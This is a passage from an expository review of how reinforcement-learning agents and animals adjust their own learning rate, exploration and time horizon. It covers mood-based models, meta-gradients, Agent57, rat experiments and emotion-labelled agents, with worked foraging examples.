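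Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, question whether mood tracks reward. They had 75 people bet on one of two cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won. These numbers were random, so people only had to learn which car was more likely to win. If someone believes a car has an 80% chance and it wins, the surprise is 0.2 whether the car earns 10 points or 90, but the reward prediction error is 2 points in the first case and 18 in the second.

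Happiness followed the surprise about winning much more closely than the surprise about points. This held both when one car stayed better throughout and when the better car changed every 20 races. The title somewhat overstates the result, since winning is itself a kind of reward and the points may have felt abstract. Still, the result suggests that mood responds most to the errors people can learn from.

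The same experiment raises another problem for the momentum theory. When the better car kept changing, people raised their learning rate from 0.16 to 0.47, but their happiness depended on about as many past races as before. If mood tracked momentum well, it should have discounted old races faster under these conditions. People evidently adjusted their learning rate without adjusting the memory behind their mood, so a single parameter does not set both.

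*How mood tunes prediction* extends the idea of momentum from reward to an agent's prediction errors in general, and treats mood as a sign of whether those errors are rising or falling.

### Whether mood is a meta-parameter

Changing the perceived reward has different effects from changing α. If a tree always has ten berries, a bird with any fixed α between 0 and 1 will eventually expect ten. A bird whose mood stays at 0.5, with f at 1.2, will come to expect 10.95. Mood can also reverse the direction of learning. If the bird expects 10.5 berries and gets ten, its error is −0.5, and α affects only how far the estimate falls. In a good mood, the bird perceives the ten berries as 10.95, so the error is +0.45 and the estimate rises.

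Mood is harder to distinguish from β, because a mood that enlarged every value equally would affect choices just as a higher β does. The wheel-of-fortune design separates the two by having people learn about some machines before the draw and others after it. If two machines are equally good, a higher β would still leave people choosing each one 50% of the time. But if mood leads someone with a β of 1 to value one machine at 10 and the other at 10.95, they pick the second 72% of the time.

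The mood in Eldar and Niv's model adjusts none of the meta-parameters on Doya's list, so evidence for the model is not evidence for Doya's proposal. On a broader definition, though, sensitivity to reward is also a meta-parameter, because it affects how the bird learns about every tree. Mood then adjusts this sensitivity, f^m, and the fixed trait f determines how strongly it does so. Mood is global in the sense that one event affects learning about many unrelated things, but it changes only one process. An agent that did all this would have a functional mood, but the equations do not require it to feel anything.

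Changing the reward can still have some of the same effects as changing a setting. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, built agents that judged each reward partly against an aspiration level. If the bird aspires to five berries and every familiar bush gives two or three, all of them disappoint it, so it explores new ones without any change in its setting for random choice. These agents often collected more real reward than ordinary learners, although they were less happy by the same subjective measure.

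According to *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, happier people were, if anything, less sensitive to losses in one task, but there was no such relationship in another. Mood may also affect α and β through confidence. Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, added confidence as a second variable to Eldar and Niv's model and fitted it to the choices of 22 people. Mood changed perceived reward and confidence, and low confidence raised both the learning rate and exploration. A bad mood could therefore make people explore more by making them less sure of what they know. The team calculated mood from past prediction errors and didn't ask participants how they felt, so the study links exploration to a record of surprises, not to reported mood. Engineers can let such a record set an artificial agent's exploration directly.

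## How an agent can set its own learning rate, exploration and time horizon

To adjust its own settings, an agent needs something to measure, such as whether its rewards are rising or how uncertain its estimates are, and a rule that turns the measurement into a value of α, β or γ. It does not need a mood, and engineers have built many such rules since the 1990s, mostly without reference to emotion.

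### Changing a setting and keeping what helps

Schweighofer and Doya's method of 2003 learns each setting by trial and error, much as the bird learns which tree is best. The agent adds a small random amount n to a setting, keeps the altered value for a while, and checks whether its rewards improve. To do this it maintains a medium-term average of reward, M, and a long-term average, L:

M ← M + (r − M)/τ₁

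L ← L + (M − L)/τ₂

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ fix how many steps each average covers. If b is the usual value of the setting, the update in its simplest form is

b ← b + μn(M − L)

where μ is the learning rate for the setting itself. Suppose the bird's usual β is 2, the random change is +0.5 and μ is 0.1. The bird forages for a while with a β of 2.5, and M comes to exceed L by 0.4. Its usual β then rises by 0.02. If M had ended up 0.4 below L, its usual β would have fallen by 0.02.

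One trial proves little, because the berries may have increased after rain. But rain is as likely to follow a negative n as a positive one, so its effects cancel out over many trials, while the effects of the setting add up. The agent can therefore vary α, β and γ at the same time, provided the random changes are independent, although learning this way is slow.

Schweighofer and Doya tested the method on a simulated decision task and on a control problem with non-linear dynamics. They reported that it robustly found suitable settings and adjusted them over time, in both stable and changing environments. They also suggested that the bursts and background level of dopamine could together carry the signal the method needs. Dopamine would then help to set α, β and γ as well as carrying δ.

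People may adjust their learning in a similar way. *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process* applies a rule of the same form to movement learning, where the settings are how much a person corrects after an error and how much they retain. The rule predicts that people will learn faster or more slowly depending on which earns them more, and experiments with 20 people per group confirmed this.

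Khamassi and Tzafestas (2016), in *Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning*, removed the random changes. Their agent raises β when M is above L and lowers it when M is below L. The designers built in the rule that falling rewards call for exploration, so the agent doesn't have to discover it and responds much faster. But it would respond wrongly in a world where exploring while rewards are falling is dangerous.

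The difference M − L is close to what the momentum theory calls mood, since it is positive when rewards are rising and negative when they are falling. It also fades in the same way. Suppose τ₁ is 10 and τ₂ is 100, and the bird has long found two berries per trip when its bush dies. After ten empty trips, M is about 0.7 and L about 1.9, so β drops sharply. After 300 empty trips, both averages are close to zero and β is almost back to normal, although the bird is still finding nothing.

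Khamassi and Tzafestas tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to hold a person's attention. The robot chose among six actions and picked a number between −100 and 100 for each, such as how fast to move. The person's engagement rose only when the robot chose the right action with a number near the right value, and the right combination changed every 1,000 steps. The rule also controlled how widely the robot varied the number.

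Even when the researchers optimised a fixed level of exploration, engagement never rose above about 6 out of 10. A rival method, which explored according to its uncertainty about each action, adapted faster at first, but its best engagement declined as the simulation went on. In one run, it had blended the two situations and was choosing each action half the time. The agent that compared averages was slower at the start, but later explored only briefly after each change and reached an engagement of 10. The researchers ran each method only ten times, on a task with a single state, and their rule did not adjust α or γ.

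### Using uncertainty to set α and β

For a foraging bird, a fall in reward is a sign that something is wrong, but a few empty visits to an unreliable bush are no reason to change anything. An agent that estimates its own uncertainty can tell these cases apart.

*Control of exploitation-exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning* did this in 2002 for agents in mazes with barriers they could not see. The agent estimates how likely each passage is to be open, and its confidence fades if it doesn't go back to check. Suppose the bird has tried a gap in a hedge eight times and found it open every time. The method's formula puts the chance that the gap is open at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. If the bird then stays away, and each trip elsewhere reduces the weight of those eight observations by 10%, its estimate falls to 79% after ten trips and eventually approaches 50%. The agent sets β based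 on how variable the results of its actions are and on signs that the maze has changed. It adapted well when barriers moved.

A more recent agent takes its formulas directly from neuroscience. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, combined Doya's list with Yu and Dayan's theory of expected and unexpected uncertainty, and called the result the Doya-DaYu agent. It consists of several learners that estimate the same values. The variance between their estimates, E, is large when the agent knows little about an option, and stands for unexpected uncertainty. The variance of the rewards themselves, A, stands for expected uncertainty. The agent then sets

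α = E/(E + A)

β = 1/(average of E over all actions)

Suppose a bush gives nothing or four berries with equal odds, so the variance of its payoff, A, is 4. If five learners value the bush at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the variance of their estimates, E, is 0.02 and the learning rate α is 0.005. Another empty visit should then barely change the bird's estimate. If the learners' estimates are instead 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, E is 2 and α is 0.33. If E is the same for every other bush, the inverse temperature β is 50 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A higher E therefore makes the bird learn faster and choose more randomly.

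The formula for α has a good theoretical basis because it has the same form as the gain in a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The formula for β is harder to defend. If every reward doubles, Q doubles, but E becomes four times as large and β falls to a quarter, so βQ is halved. The agent would choose more randomly just because its rewards were counted in half-berries instead of berries. Dividing by the square root of E would avoid this.

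Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated choice among five options. Each option's payoff had a mean between −5 and 5 and a standard deviation between almost 0 and 2. After every 500 choices there was a 40% chance that all the payoffs would change. The team measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option.

The agent's α and randomness rose sharply after each change and then declined. At first it did worse than an ordinary softmax agent and a method that favours options whose value is uncertain. By the end of each period it did better than both, and its total regret over 210 runs was lower. It improved further when the researchers gave it the true variance of each option, and it did best when they also gave it the correct level of uncertainty.

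This suggests that the formulas are sound and that estimating the uncertainties is the hard part. One reason may be that the agent estimates A as a running average of δ². When the payoffs change suddenly, δ² becomes large, so the agent temporarily attributes part of the change to noise and α rises less than it should.

This experiment has no γ because each choice brings its reward immediately. Lee and colleagues left out serotonin because they found no agreed theory of what determines its level. They modelled the background level of noradrenaline, whereas Doya had based his argument on its bursts. In their agent, more noradrenaline therefore means a lower β. They have proposed using light to stimulate or inhibit noradrenaline neurons in mice just before each choice, to see whether the choices become more or less random. The agent's success is not evidence about noradrenaline, since the formulas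 would work equally well without being linked to any chemical.

### Choosing settings by their results

Engineers can also search for good settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the most successful candidates with small random changes. Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003) used one in simulated foraging in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*. It found good values for settings such as the learning rate and the temperature, although the best value of one depended strongly on the others.

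In that kind of simulated evolution, every generation starts learning from scratch. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) let the learning carry over in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition*. They ran 12 copies of a game-playing agent with slightly different settings. After every 100 games, the best copy continued unchanged, and they replaced the other 11 with copies of agents chosen in proportion to their scores. Each replacement inherited its parent's settings and everything the parent had learned, and occasionally a setting changed by a few per cent.

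| Game | Average score with settings tuned by hand | Average score with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris with only S and Z pieces | 263 | 345 |
| Tetris on a small board | 4,900 | 9,000 |

In three Atari video games, the improvement was at least 62%. Running twelve agents takes far more computation than running one, but that does not explain the whole gain in Tetris, because the best single runs with hand-tuned settings scored only 320 and 5,300.

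Elfwing and colleagues selected the copies by their game score rather than by the discounted reward each was trying to maximise. This matters most for γ, because an agent that sets its own horizon has to judge the result by a standard that does not depend on γ. The same rewards add up to more under a higher γ, so an agent that chose γ to maximise its discounted reward would always raise it, even if it played no better.

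*Agent57* (2020) applies the same principle within a single agent. The agent learns a set of policies, each with its own γ and its own novelty weight, which determines how much extra reward it gets for reaching unfamiliar situations. (The paper calls this weight β, but it is not the inverse temperature.) Before each game, a controller picks a pair of these settings. It uses the resulting scores to favour pairs that have recently done well, while still trying the others.

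The controller let the designers include very high discount factors, which some games need but which made learning unstable when used in every game. It could also reduce the novelty weight when the novelty bonus was too large relative to the real reward. On ten difficult games, adding the controller to an older agent raised its score by close to 20% on a scale based on human performance. The complete agent was the first to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of an Atari test set.

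Meta-gradients replace trial and error with calculus. The agent works out how its latest error would have differed if α had been slightly higher when it last learned. Suppose the bird values a bush at 1, α is 0.1, and the bush yields three berries. The error is 2, so the estimate rises to 1.2. If the next visit again yields three, the error is 1.8, and it would have been smaller with a higher α. Minimising the squared error leads to a simple rule:

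α ← α + η × (previous error) × (present error)

With η at 0.01, α rises to 0.136. If the second visit had yielded nothing, the error would have been −1.2 and α would have fallen to 0.076. Two errors in the same direction suggest that the bird is learning too slowly, while two in opposite directions suggest that it is responding to random variation. Richard Sutton published a method based on this idea in 1992.

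Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver extended the approach to γ in large networks in *Meta-gradient reinforcement learning* (2018), judging each change by a return with a fixed discount factor. Their agent set a record at the time on the same 57 Atari games. But meta-gradients usually account only for a change's short-term effects, and Lee and colleagues note that the calculated gradients can be very noisy.

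Ordinary meta-gradients are also slow to adapt to change. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes agents whose task switched at regular intervals. With ordinary meta-gradients, rewards took a long time to recover after each switch, and raising η did not solve the problem. The researchers then gave the adjuster recent rewards as input and had it learn a function from those rewards to the exploration setting. The agents recovered faster, and exploration came to respond strongly to drops in reward. These agents learned a link between reward and exploration like the one Khamassi and Tzafestas had written into their agent by hand.

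These results are all several years old, and newer work goes beyond tuning single settings. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used meta-gradients to learn the update rule itself from the experience of many agents in many environments. A neural network determines what each agent should predict and how the agent should change, replacing a formula with an α and a γ that people can inspect. The learned rule outperformed the best hand-designed ones on the Atari games and also worked well in environments it had not been trained on.

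In practice, engineers still train many large networks with Adam, an optimiser from 2014 that adjusts the step size separately for each connection, and they usually schedule the overall learning rate in advance. The most widely used automatic adjustment is therefore local, which is very different from a chemical that broadcasts one learning rate, α, to the whole brain.

### The settings of the adjuster

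Any rule that adjusts an agent's settings has settings of its own. Schweighofer and Doya's rule adjusts three settings but needs at least four others, including μ, τ₁, τ₂ and the size of the random changes. Elfwing and colleagues call these meta-meta-parameters and object that choosing them is not trivial. Another rule could tune μ, but it would also have a learning rate that needs tuning, and so on.

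Other methods also add parameters that have to be set. The Doya-DaYu agent needs a learning rate for its estimate of A. In the maze agent, someone has to decide how fast confidence fades, which means guessing how often mazes change. *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Adaptation as a Mechanism for Learning in Brains and Machines* describes a learner that explores by random drift and tunes the size of the drift by the same mechanism. When its target switched from +1 to −1, it adapted faster than a learner with a fixed drift size, but the equations for adjusting the drift size contain three new constants.

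Schweighofer and Doya's answer depends on the same values of μ and τ working in many environments, while the best α and β differ between environments. If so, an agent benefits from having the adjuster even though somebody had to set μ and τ, and it doesn't need a second adjuster to set them. In an animal, natural selection could have fixed these values.

Elfwing and colleagues' results give some support for this. Their method also has four constants: the number of copies, the number of games per round, and the probability and size of random changes. They chose the values in preliminary experiments on one version of Tetris and used them unchanged for the other version and for the Atari games. The method also learned efficiently from unsuitable starting values of α and γ.

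There is also a theoretical reason to expect the upper level to be less sensitive to poor settings. In a stable world, a poor α can hurt the bird on every trip, whereas a poor μ mostly delays finding a good α. The argument is weaker in a changing world. If the valley changes every 50 trips and the adjuster needs 1,000 to find a good α, the bird will settle on a compromise that suits the average rate of change, and will never learn faster just after a change. Robustness therefore answers the regress best when adjustment is slow, while rapid adjustment, the kind that resembles emotion, depends more on getting the adjuster's own timing right.

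### Rats whose settings followed their average reward

Cinotti, Coutureau and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long-term changes in rat behaviour*, looked for this kind of adjustment in 24 rats over 24 days. The rats chose among three levers. In easy blocks, the best lever gave food 87.5% of the time and the others 6.25% each. In hard blocks, the best lever gave food 62.5% of the time and the others 18.75% each. The best lever changed every 24 trials without warning.

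The rats improved over the 24 days. At the end of easy blocks, they chose the best lever 45% of the time in the first six sessions and 63% in the last six. They also became less likely to abandon the best lever just after it rewarded them. A learner with fixed settings could not reproduce these changes, even when it carried its estimates over from one day to the next.

The team then let one setting depend on a running average of reward, R:

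β = β₀ + mR or α = α₀ + mR

Both versions reproduced the improvement. The β version predicted the rats' individual choices better, but simulations of the α version came slightly closer to their overall behaviour, and the team found no reliable way to choose between them. In the β version, 22 of the 24 rats chose more consistently as their average reward rose. In the α version, 16 rats learned faster as rewards rose and 8 learned more slowly. This result fits poorly with the idea that a successful animal should lower α to protect what it knows.

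These formulas use the level of reward, while Schweighofer and Doya's rule uses the difference between two averages of reward. A rat that always does well would keep a high β under Cinotti and colleagues' model, but Khamassi and Tzafestas's robot would return to its usual β once success became normal.

The experiment also cannot fully separate reward from time, because the rats earned more over the days. Cinotti and colleagues compared their models with ones in which α or β simply rose with practice, and the β version did better. They still suggest alternating long rich and poor periods to test this properly. If reward controls β, a long poor period should make experienced rats explore more again.

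In an earlier experiment by the same group, blocking dopamine receptors made rats explore more without changing their learning rate. The group therefore suspects that background dopamine signals the average reward and sets β, whereas Doya had proposed that noradrenaline sets β.

### Three time scales of adjustment

These systems adjust their settings at very different speeds. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes learning as happening on several time scales at once, with slow learning making later learning faster. Three time scales matter for an agent's settings.

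An agent's settings drift during training as it becomes more skilled. In one published timetable for Atari agents, 1 − γ and α both shrink by 2% at each stage, so the agent goes from short-sighted and quick to learn to far-sighted and slow to learn. The competing Tetris agents' average α also fell, roughly tenfold, without a preset timetable. The rats' changes over 24 days are another example of this drift. In the α version of the model, R averages over about 300 trials, or roughly two daily sessions.

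Different tasks need different meta-parameter values. The Atari controller can settle on a long horizon in one game and a short one in another, and simulated evolution can fit an agent to a family of tasks before the agent begins to learn.

Within an episode, such as a single game or one morning's foraging, an agent adjusts its settings based on what has just happened. The table shows how soon each method can adjust them.

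| Method | What it adjusts | Earliest change |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel competition (Elfwing and colleagues) | α, γ, randomness of choice and others | after 100 games |
| Atari controller (*Agent57*) | γ and novelty weight | at the next game |
| Comparison of two averages (Khamassi and Tzafestas) | β and variation of movements | at the next step |
| Doya-DaYu agent (Lee and colleagues) | α and β | at the next step |

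Only methods that can react within an episode could respond to a hawk's shadow in time. None of the methods in the table adjusts γ that quickly, although a sudden danger is a good reason to shorten the time horizon.

An agent can also adapt within an episode without changing any explicit setting. OIST describes a recurrent network, one that feeds its own activity back into itself, that researchers trained on many versions of a choice task. After they froze its connections, it still adapted to new reward probabilities because its changing activity kept track of recent choices and rewards. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. Such systems have no α to read off during the episode, so a researcher would have to estimate the network's learning speed from its choices, as researchers do with rats.

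## Agents whose mood or emotion signals set exploration and learning

Some designers call the signal that adjusts an agent's settings its affect, mood or emotion. When the goal moved in simulated mazes, agents that explored more as their rewards fell found it faster than agents with a fixed exploration setting (β). There is less evidence that linking named emotions such as fear and anger to particular settings helps, and designers disagree about which emotion should control which setting.

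### A maze agent with a mood

Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, defined artificial affect as a measure of how well an agent is doing compared with what it is used to. As in Schweighofer and Doya's method, the agent compares a recent average of reward, over 50 steps, with a longer one, over 375 steps. It turns the difference into a number e between 0 and 1, and a high e means rewards have recently improved.

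Affect then sets the inverse temperature, β. Broekens tried two opposite rules:

Good mood, less exploration: β = βmin + e(βmax − βmin)

Good mood, more exploration: β = βmin + (1 − e)(βmax − βmin)

If β can vary between 3 and 6, an e of 0.9 gives a β of 5.7 when good mood reduces exploration and 3.3 when good mood increases exploration. A bird that values two paths at 1 and 0.5 takes the better one 95% of the time with a β of 5.7 and 84% of the time with a β of 3.3.

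One of the two test mazes had food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. Only one arm gave a reward at any time, and the reward switched arms without warning after every 200 trials. Across 800 runs, the agents that explored more in a bad mood needed the fewest steps to find the new goal. At the third and fourth switches, agents with a fixed β needed roughly 1.25 to 2 times as many steps. Agents with a low fixed β came closest to the mood-driven agents, but they kept wandering and never settled on the shortest, four-step route. By the fourth switch, the benefit of mood lasted for only one trial, because the agents already knew both arms and only had to turn the other way at the junction.

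The other maze had candy worth 0.25 near the start and food worth 1 farther away. Agents that explored less in a good mood learned to collect the candy as quickly as agents with a high fixed β, and later switched to the food. An agent with β fixed at 4 also found the food, but it took much longer to earn as much. Agents that explored more in a good mood did poorly. Broekens playfully describes the successful agent as getting bored. Once it collects the candy routinely, the two averages match, so e and β fall from their peaks and the agent tries other paths.

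This depended partly on the discount factor γ, which mood did not control. Broekens raised it by hand from 0.7 to 0.8 for this maze. Food worth four times as much as the candy justifies a detour of up to six steps when γ is 0.8, but only three when it is 0.7.

The candy result also lacks an important comparison, with an agent whose β is fixed at 5, the midpoint of the 2 to 8 range over which mood varied it. Broekens ran such an agent but left it out of the graphs, saying it added nothing to the analysis. Broekens also acknowledges that annealing and other standard methods are far better at solving a maze that never changes. The moving-goal maze is therefore better evidence for mood.

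In these agents, the designer decides in advance whether a bad mood raises or lowers β. Schweighofer and Doya's method instead makes small random changes to β and keeps those that help. Hogewoning, Broekens and colleagues (2007), in *Strategies for Affect-Controlled Action-Selection in Soar-RL*, examined a hybrid of the two methods meant to combine their strengths. Broekens warned in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* that results in this field are hard to generalise, because small differences between test scenarios can change them considerably.

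### Mood and the number of actions an agent imagines

Mood can also control how much an agent simulates before it acts. Broekens and Verbeek (2005), in *Simulation, emotion and information processing*, built agents that simulate one step ahead. The agent feeds the expected result of a possible action into its model as if it had happened, which shifts the values it assigns to its options. It then chooses an action and restores the original values.

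In earlier tests with fixed strategies, imagining every possible next action usually worked best. But when the agent had a clear goal and a high learning rate, imagining only the most promising action could work better. Broekens and Verbeek therefore let the agent's recent success determine how many actions it imagined. This agent performed at least as well as agents with a fixed strategy and used much less simulation.

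In a later version, described in *Affect and Learning*, the agent simulates only the most promising next action when its mood is good and all possible next actions when its mood is bad. If it has four actions to choose from and is in a good mood on three quarters of its steps, it simulates an average of 1.75 actions per step instead of 4.

The gain here is less computation rather than more reward. The same kind of signal proved useful for two processes, but in separate agents. The agents whose mood set β did not imagine anything, and those that imagined actions always picked the option with the highest adjusted value. The results therefore do not show whether one mood can control both processes well at once.

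### Whether a good mood should increase or reduce exploration

Broekens's maze results favour less exploration in a good mood, but some psychological evidence suggests more. Broekens discusses an experiment by Dreisbach and Goschke (2004) in which people responded to items in one colour, say red, and ignored items in another, say blue. People in a good mood adapted more easily when the target changed to a new colour and red became the distraction, but less easily when blue became the target and the new colour was the distraction. Dreisbach and Goschke concluded that positive affect makes people more flexible but also more distractible, which is closer to a low β than a high one.

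Broekens suggests that the good mood may have acted as a reward, strengthening the habit of ignoring blue, which people then had to unlearn when blue became the target. This explains the second result better than the first. If a good mood rewarded responses to red, red should have become harder to ignore, but people in a good mood ignored it more easily. Broekens calls the explanation speculative and thinks both directions are probably right in different tasks.

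*Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* proposes a simulation to test the opposite link. People in a good mood tend to focus on the big picture, so Broekens suggests testing whether an agent explores more when its prediction errors are biased upwards and less when they are biased downwards.

Results from animals are also mixed. Most of the rats in Cinotti and colleagues' experiment chose more consistently as their average reward rose, which agrees with the results from the maze agents. But stress, an unpleasant state, raised β in the calmer strain of mice, making their choices less random.

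In *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, Hoey and MacKinnon (2019) describe a theory in which uncertainty about how to act creates negative affect, which motivates people to reduce the uncertainty. This could raise or lower β, because a bird that does not know which bush to visit can either explore until it finds out or stop hesitating and stick to a familiar route.

The best response depends on why things are going badly. A dead bush and a hunting hawk both reduce the bird's recent reward, but only the dead bush is a good reason to explore. The bird therefore cannot determine which way to change β from a single number for good or bad mood, and would also need to appraise the cause.

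### Fear, anger and surprise as controls for Doya's terms

Some agents have several named emotions instead of one mood. Shi and colleagues (2012) linked joy to δ, anger to β, fear to α and relief to γ. In their agent, joy comes from increasing positive reward, fear from increasing negative reward, and anger from decreasing positive reward.

von Haugwitz (2012), in *Modulating Reinforcement-Learning Parameters Using Agent Emotions*, assigned the emotions differently:

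| Term | Shi and colleagues | von Haugwitz |
|---|---|---|
| δ | joy | no direct link, but a change in happiness serves as the reward |
| β | anger | anger, which lowers β |
| α | fear | surprise, which lowers α |
| γ | relief | fear, which lowers γ |

In both Shi's and von Haugwitz's schemes, anger affects how randomly an agent chooses. Fear changes how fast the agent learns in Shi's scheme, whereas in von Haugwitz's it makes the agent more short-sighted.

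Fear could reasonably change both the discount factor γ and the learning rate. If the hawk raises the risk of death from 10% to 30% per step, the appropriate γ falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the value of the four berries in the far tree falls from 2.36 to 0.67. The bird also may not survive many attacks, so it should learn quickly from the first one.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by offering a frightened animal a choice between a near reward and a larger distant one, both already familiar to it. A lower γ would immediately make the animal choose the near reward more often, whereas a change in α would have no effect until it had seen another outcome. The best evidence so far slightly favours von Haugwitz. In the more anxious strain of mice, stress lowered the fitted γ and changed α only a little, although the result could also be explained by the mice wanting to get away from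 the food hole.

The link between surprise and α also depends on how the designer defines surprise. In von Haugwitz's agents, surprise rises by a set amount when an action fails, often because of something the agent cannot control, such as another agent taking the food. The agent should largely ignore such events, so more surprise means a lower α. Von Haugwitz notes that the link should probably be reversed if the agent calculated surprise from regularly updated predictions of what will happen next. Many people would expect this reversed link, in which surprise speeds up learning, because surprise suggests that the agent's estimates are wrong. Yu and Dayan's terms, expected and unexpected uncertainty, distinguish these two cases.

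To test the scheme, von Haugwitz put four agents in a virtual world where they could pick up food, socialise, rest or do nothing. For the first three quarters of each round, fires broke out at random and forced nearby agents to flee. The emotions adjusted the settings in 20 rounds, and the settings stayed fixed in another 20. The agents with emotional control learned a little more slowly at first, but were slightly happier after the fires stopped.

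This is weak evidence that emotional control helps. The fixed agents used the settings of an agent with no surprise, fear or anger. Emotion could only lower α and γ from there and make choices more random, so the emotional agents had different settings on average. A fixed agent with those averages might have done just as well. A better control would give an agent the same sequence of settings an emotional agent had used, but at unrelated times. If the emotional agent still did better, that would suggest that the timing of its emotions matters.

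Fear could also have only a small effect, because Von Haugwitz let γ vary only between 0.1 and 0.3. Even a fearless agent gave a reward on the second step just 30% of its full weight. Von Haugwitz had also tried two other schemes, one of them inspired directly by Doya's 2002 paper, but dropped them because the results were unsatisfactory. The thesis attributes those results to an incomplete implementation and a different model of emotion, not to flaws in the schemes.

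### Emotion in recent neural networks

Researchers have also applied emotion-inspired designs to image recognition. In *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification*, Landi, Rodrigues and Chinnici (2026) trained one network to predict which emotion a picture evokes, and used its output to influence a second network that classifies pictures. A third network classifies them without any emotional input. The system then takes a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities, with weights that depend on the predicted emotion.

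Landi and colleagues compared the system with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and report improvements on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets. But the system has more networks than either baseline and learns from additional pictures. Crediting the gain to emotion would require a comparison with an equally large system whose extra network had learned something unemotional from the same pictures, such as whether they were taken indoors. The method also does not adjust α, β or γ, so even a large gain would be little evidence for or against Doya's proposal.

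Other work comes closer to the proposal. Landi and colleagues describe a system by Zare and colleagues that adjusts its learning rate according to positive and negative emotional states, and that outperformed traditional methods at recognising faces. *Emotional Competence & Adaptability*, a thesis from the University of Coimbra, tested two methods that imitate dopamine in neural networks and found that they had a negligible effect on how efficiently the networks learned. In a separate experiment in the thesis, agents' surprise and pride were correlated with exploration, much as in living beings.

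### What the emotional label adds

Broekens's maze agent would make the same choices if we renamed its affect signal "reward trend". Broekens points out that the signal could equally well represent flow, the state of absorption in an activity that is going well. In these experiments, calling the signal "mood" adds no predictions beyond those we can make from knowing that the reward trend sets β.

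To improve on the reward trend, the label must add something known about emotions that the trend leaves out. Suppose the bird loses two berries because a rival steals them, because a hawk scares it away, or because the bush is bare. The reward trend is the same in each case, so it predicts the same β. A theory of emotion may predict anger in the first case, fear in the second and disappointment in the third, with different effects on α, β and γ. If animals or people changed their settings differently after equal losses, the emotional categories would have predicted something the reward trend does not. A change in settings after the bird saw a hawk's shadow but lost no berries would also count against the reward-trend account.

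Von Haugwitz's agents can respond differently to equal losses only because the programmer built in the differences. A real test would take the links between emotions and learning settings from data on people or animals, fix them in advance, and then use them to predict choices in a new task. Hardly any such data exist, since studies of patients have not yet found a distinct combination of settings for anxiety or depression.

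Williams and colleagues (2015) trained a robot's control system to adjust how the robot navigated, and examined what it had learned only afterwards. Progress and a sense of control activated one unit, which made the robot move faster, while pain and novelty activated another, which slowed it down. The researchers then named the units "happy" and "fear". Naming them after training avoided assigning an emotion to a setting in advance, but the names had no influence on what the robot did.

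Broekens proposes testing an emotion label by checking whether the signal behaves like that emotion. For example, joy at the same joke fades with repetition, and fear of a slippery slope should lessen after each safe crossing. These tests could rule out some bad candidates, but a prediction error passes the joy test even if no theory of emotion was used to design it, because it shrinks as the reward becomes expected.

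It is also unclear how to calculate many of the evaluations that emotions depend on. Broekens gives the example of control, which could mean that the value of the agent's state changes little from one step to the next, or that its options differ widely in value. If the bird is in a state worth 3 and can fly to one worth 1 or one worth 5, its options differ by 4, so it has a lot of control in the second sense. But either move changes the value by 2, so it has little control in the first. Two designers could therefore give their agents the same emotion and get different behaviour.

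The label might still be useful to people who work with the agent. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) describes a signal, called Insight, meant to show a robot's teacher that the robot is learning even when it still fails. Insight is the average size of the last few prediction errors, regardless of sign. If the bird's last five errors were 2, −2, 2, −2 and 0, Insight would be 1.6, while the signed average would be 0. Insight therefore measures how much the estimates are changing, not whether things are going well.

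Hilpert and colleagues tested Insight on a simulated cleaning robot in a 64-square grid, with five runs of 300 episodes. The signal was high before the robot's rewards visibly improved, and it returned in shrinking waves after the robot's behaviour had settled, because the robot was still refining its estimates. It was highest when the robot broke a vase. The robot learned to avoid vases and so rarely had a chance to correct its estimates for them, which is a simpler explanation than the team's comparison to trauma.

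Insight could mislead a teacher in a less predictable world. If a bush yields either nothing or four berries with equal odds, a bird that has correctly learned the average of 2 still makes an error of 2 on every visit. Insight would stay high even though the bird had nothing left to learn. The team describes the signal as a way of presenting the prediction error to people. They do not use it to steer learning and have not yet tested it with human teachers.

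An earlier experiment found little benefit from such signals. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) asked 61 people to teach a small humanoid robot three colours. For some of them, the robot expressed joy or distress after large prediction errors, and hope or fear when it anticipated them. In one group, it also named the colour it was hoping for or afraid of. Neither version changed how fast the robot learned or how people taught it. People rated the emotional robot as somewhat more novel than the neutral one (3.7 versus 3.2 out of 5).

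Teaching a robot three colours may be too easy for its emotional display to help the teacher. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens recommend harder tasks in which the robot acts more independently and its emotions show people how they could influence it. Such a study could also show some teachers the same prediction errors on a plain moving bar instead of as emotions. If the teachers who saw emotions taught better than those who saw the bar, the emotional label would be useful even if it had no effect on how the robot set its own α or β.

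## Robots with simulated dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine

Designers of emotional agents usually start with a learning rule and add a mood that adjusts its settings, but some roboticists start by simulating small groups of neurons that release dopamine or serotonin. They let events in a real room activate these neurons and observe what the robot does. One such robot stays near the walls when its simulated serotonin is high and explores the open floor when its simulated dopamine dominates. A slow change in the level of one simulated chemical can alter how the robot responds to several kinds of event. The robot behaves somewhat like a mouse, but much of that resemblance comes from how its designer connected the simulated neurons.

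### How a neurorobot differs from an agent with four settings

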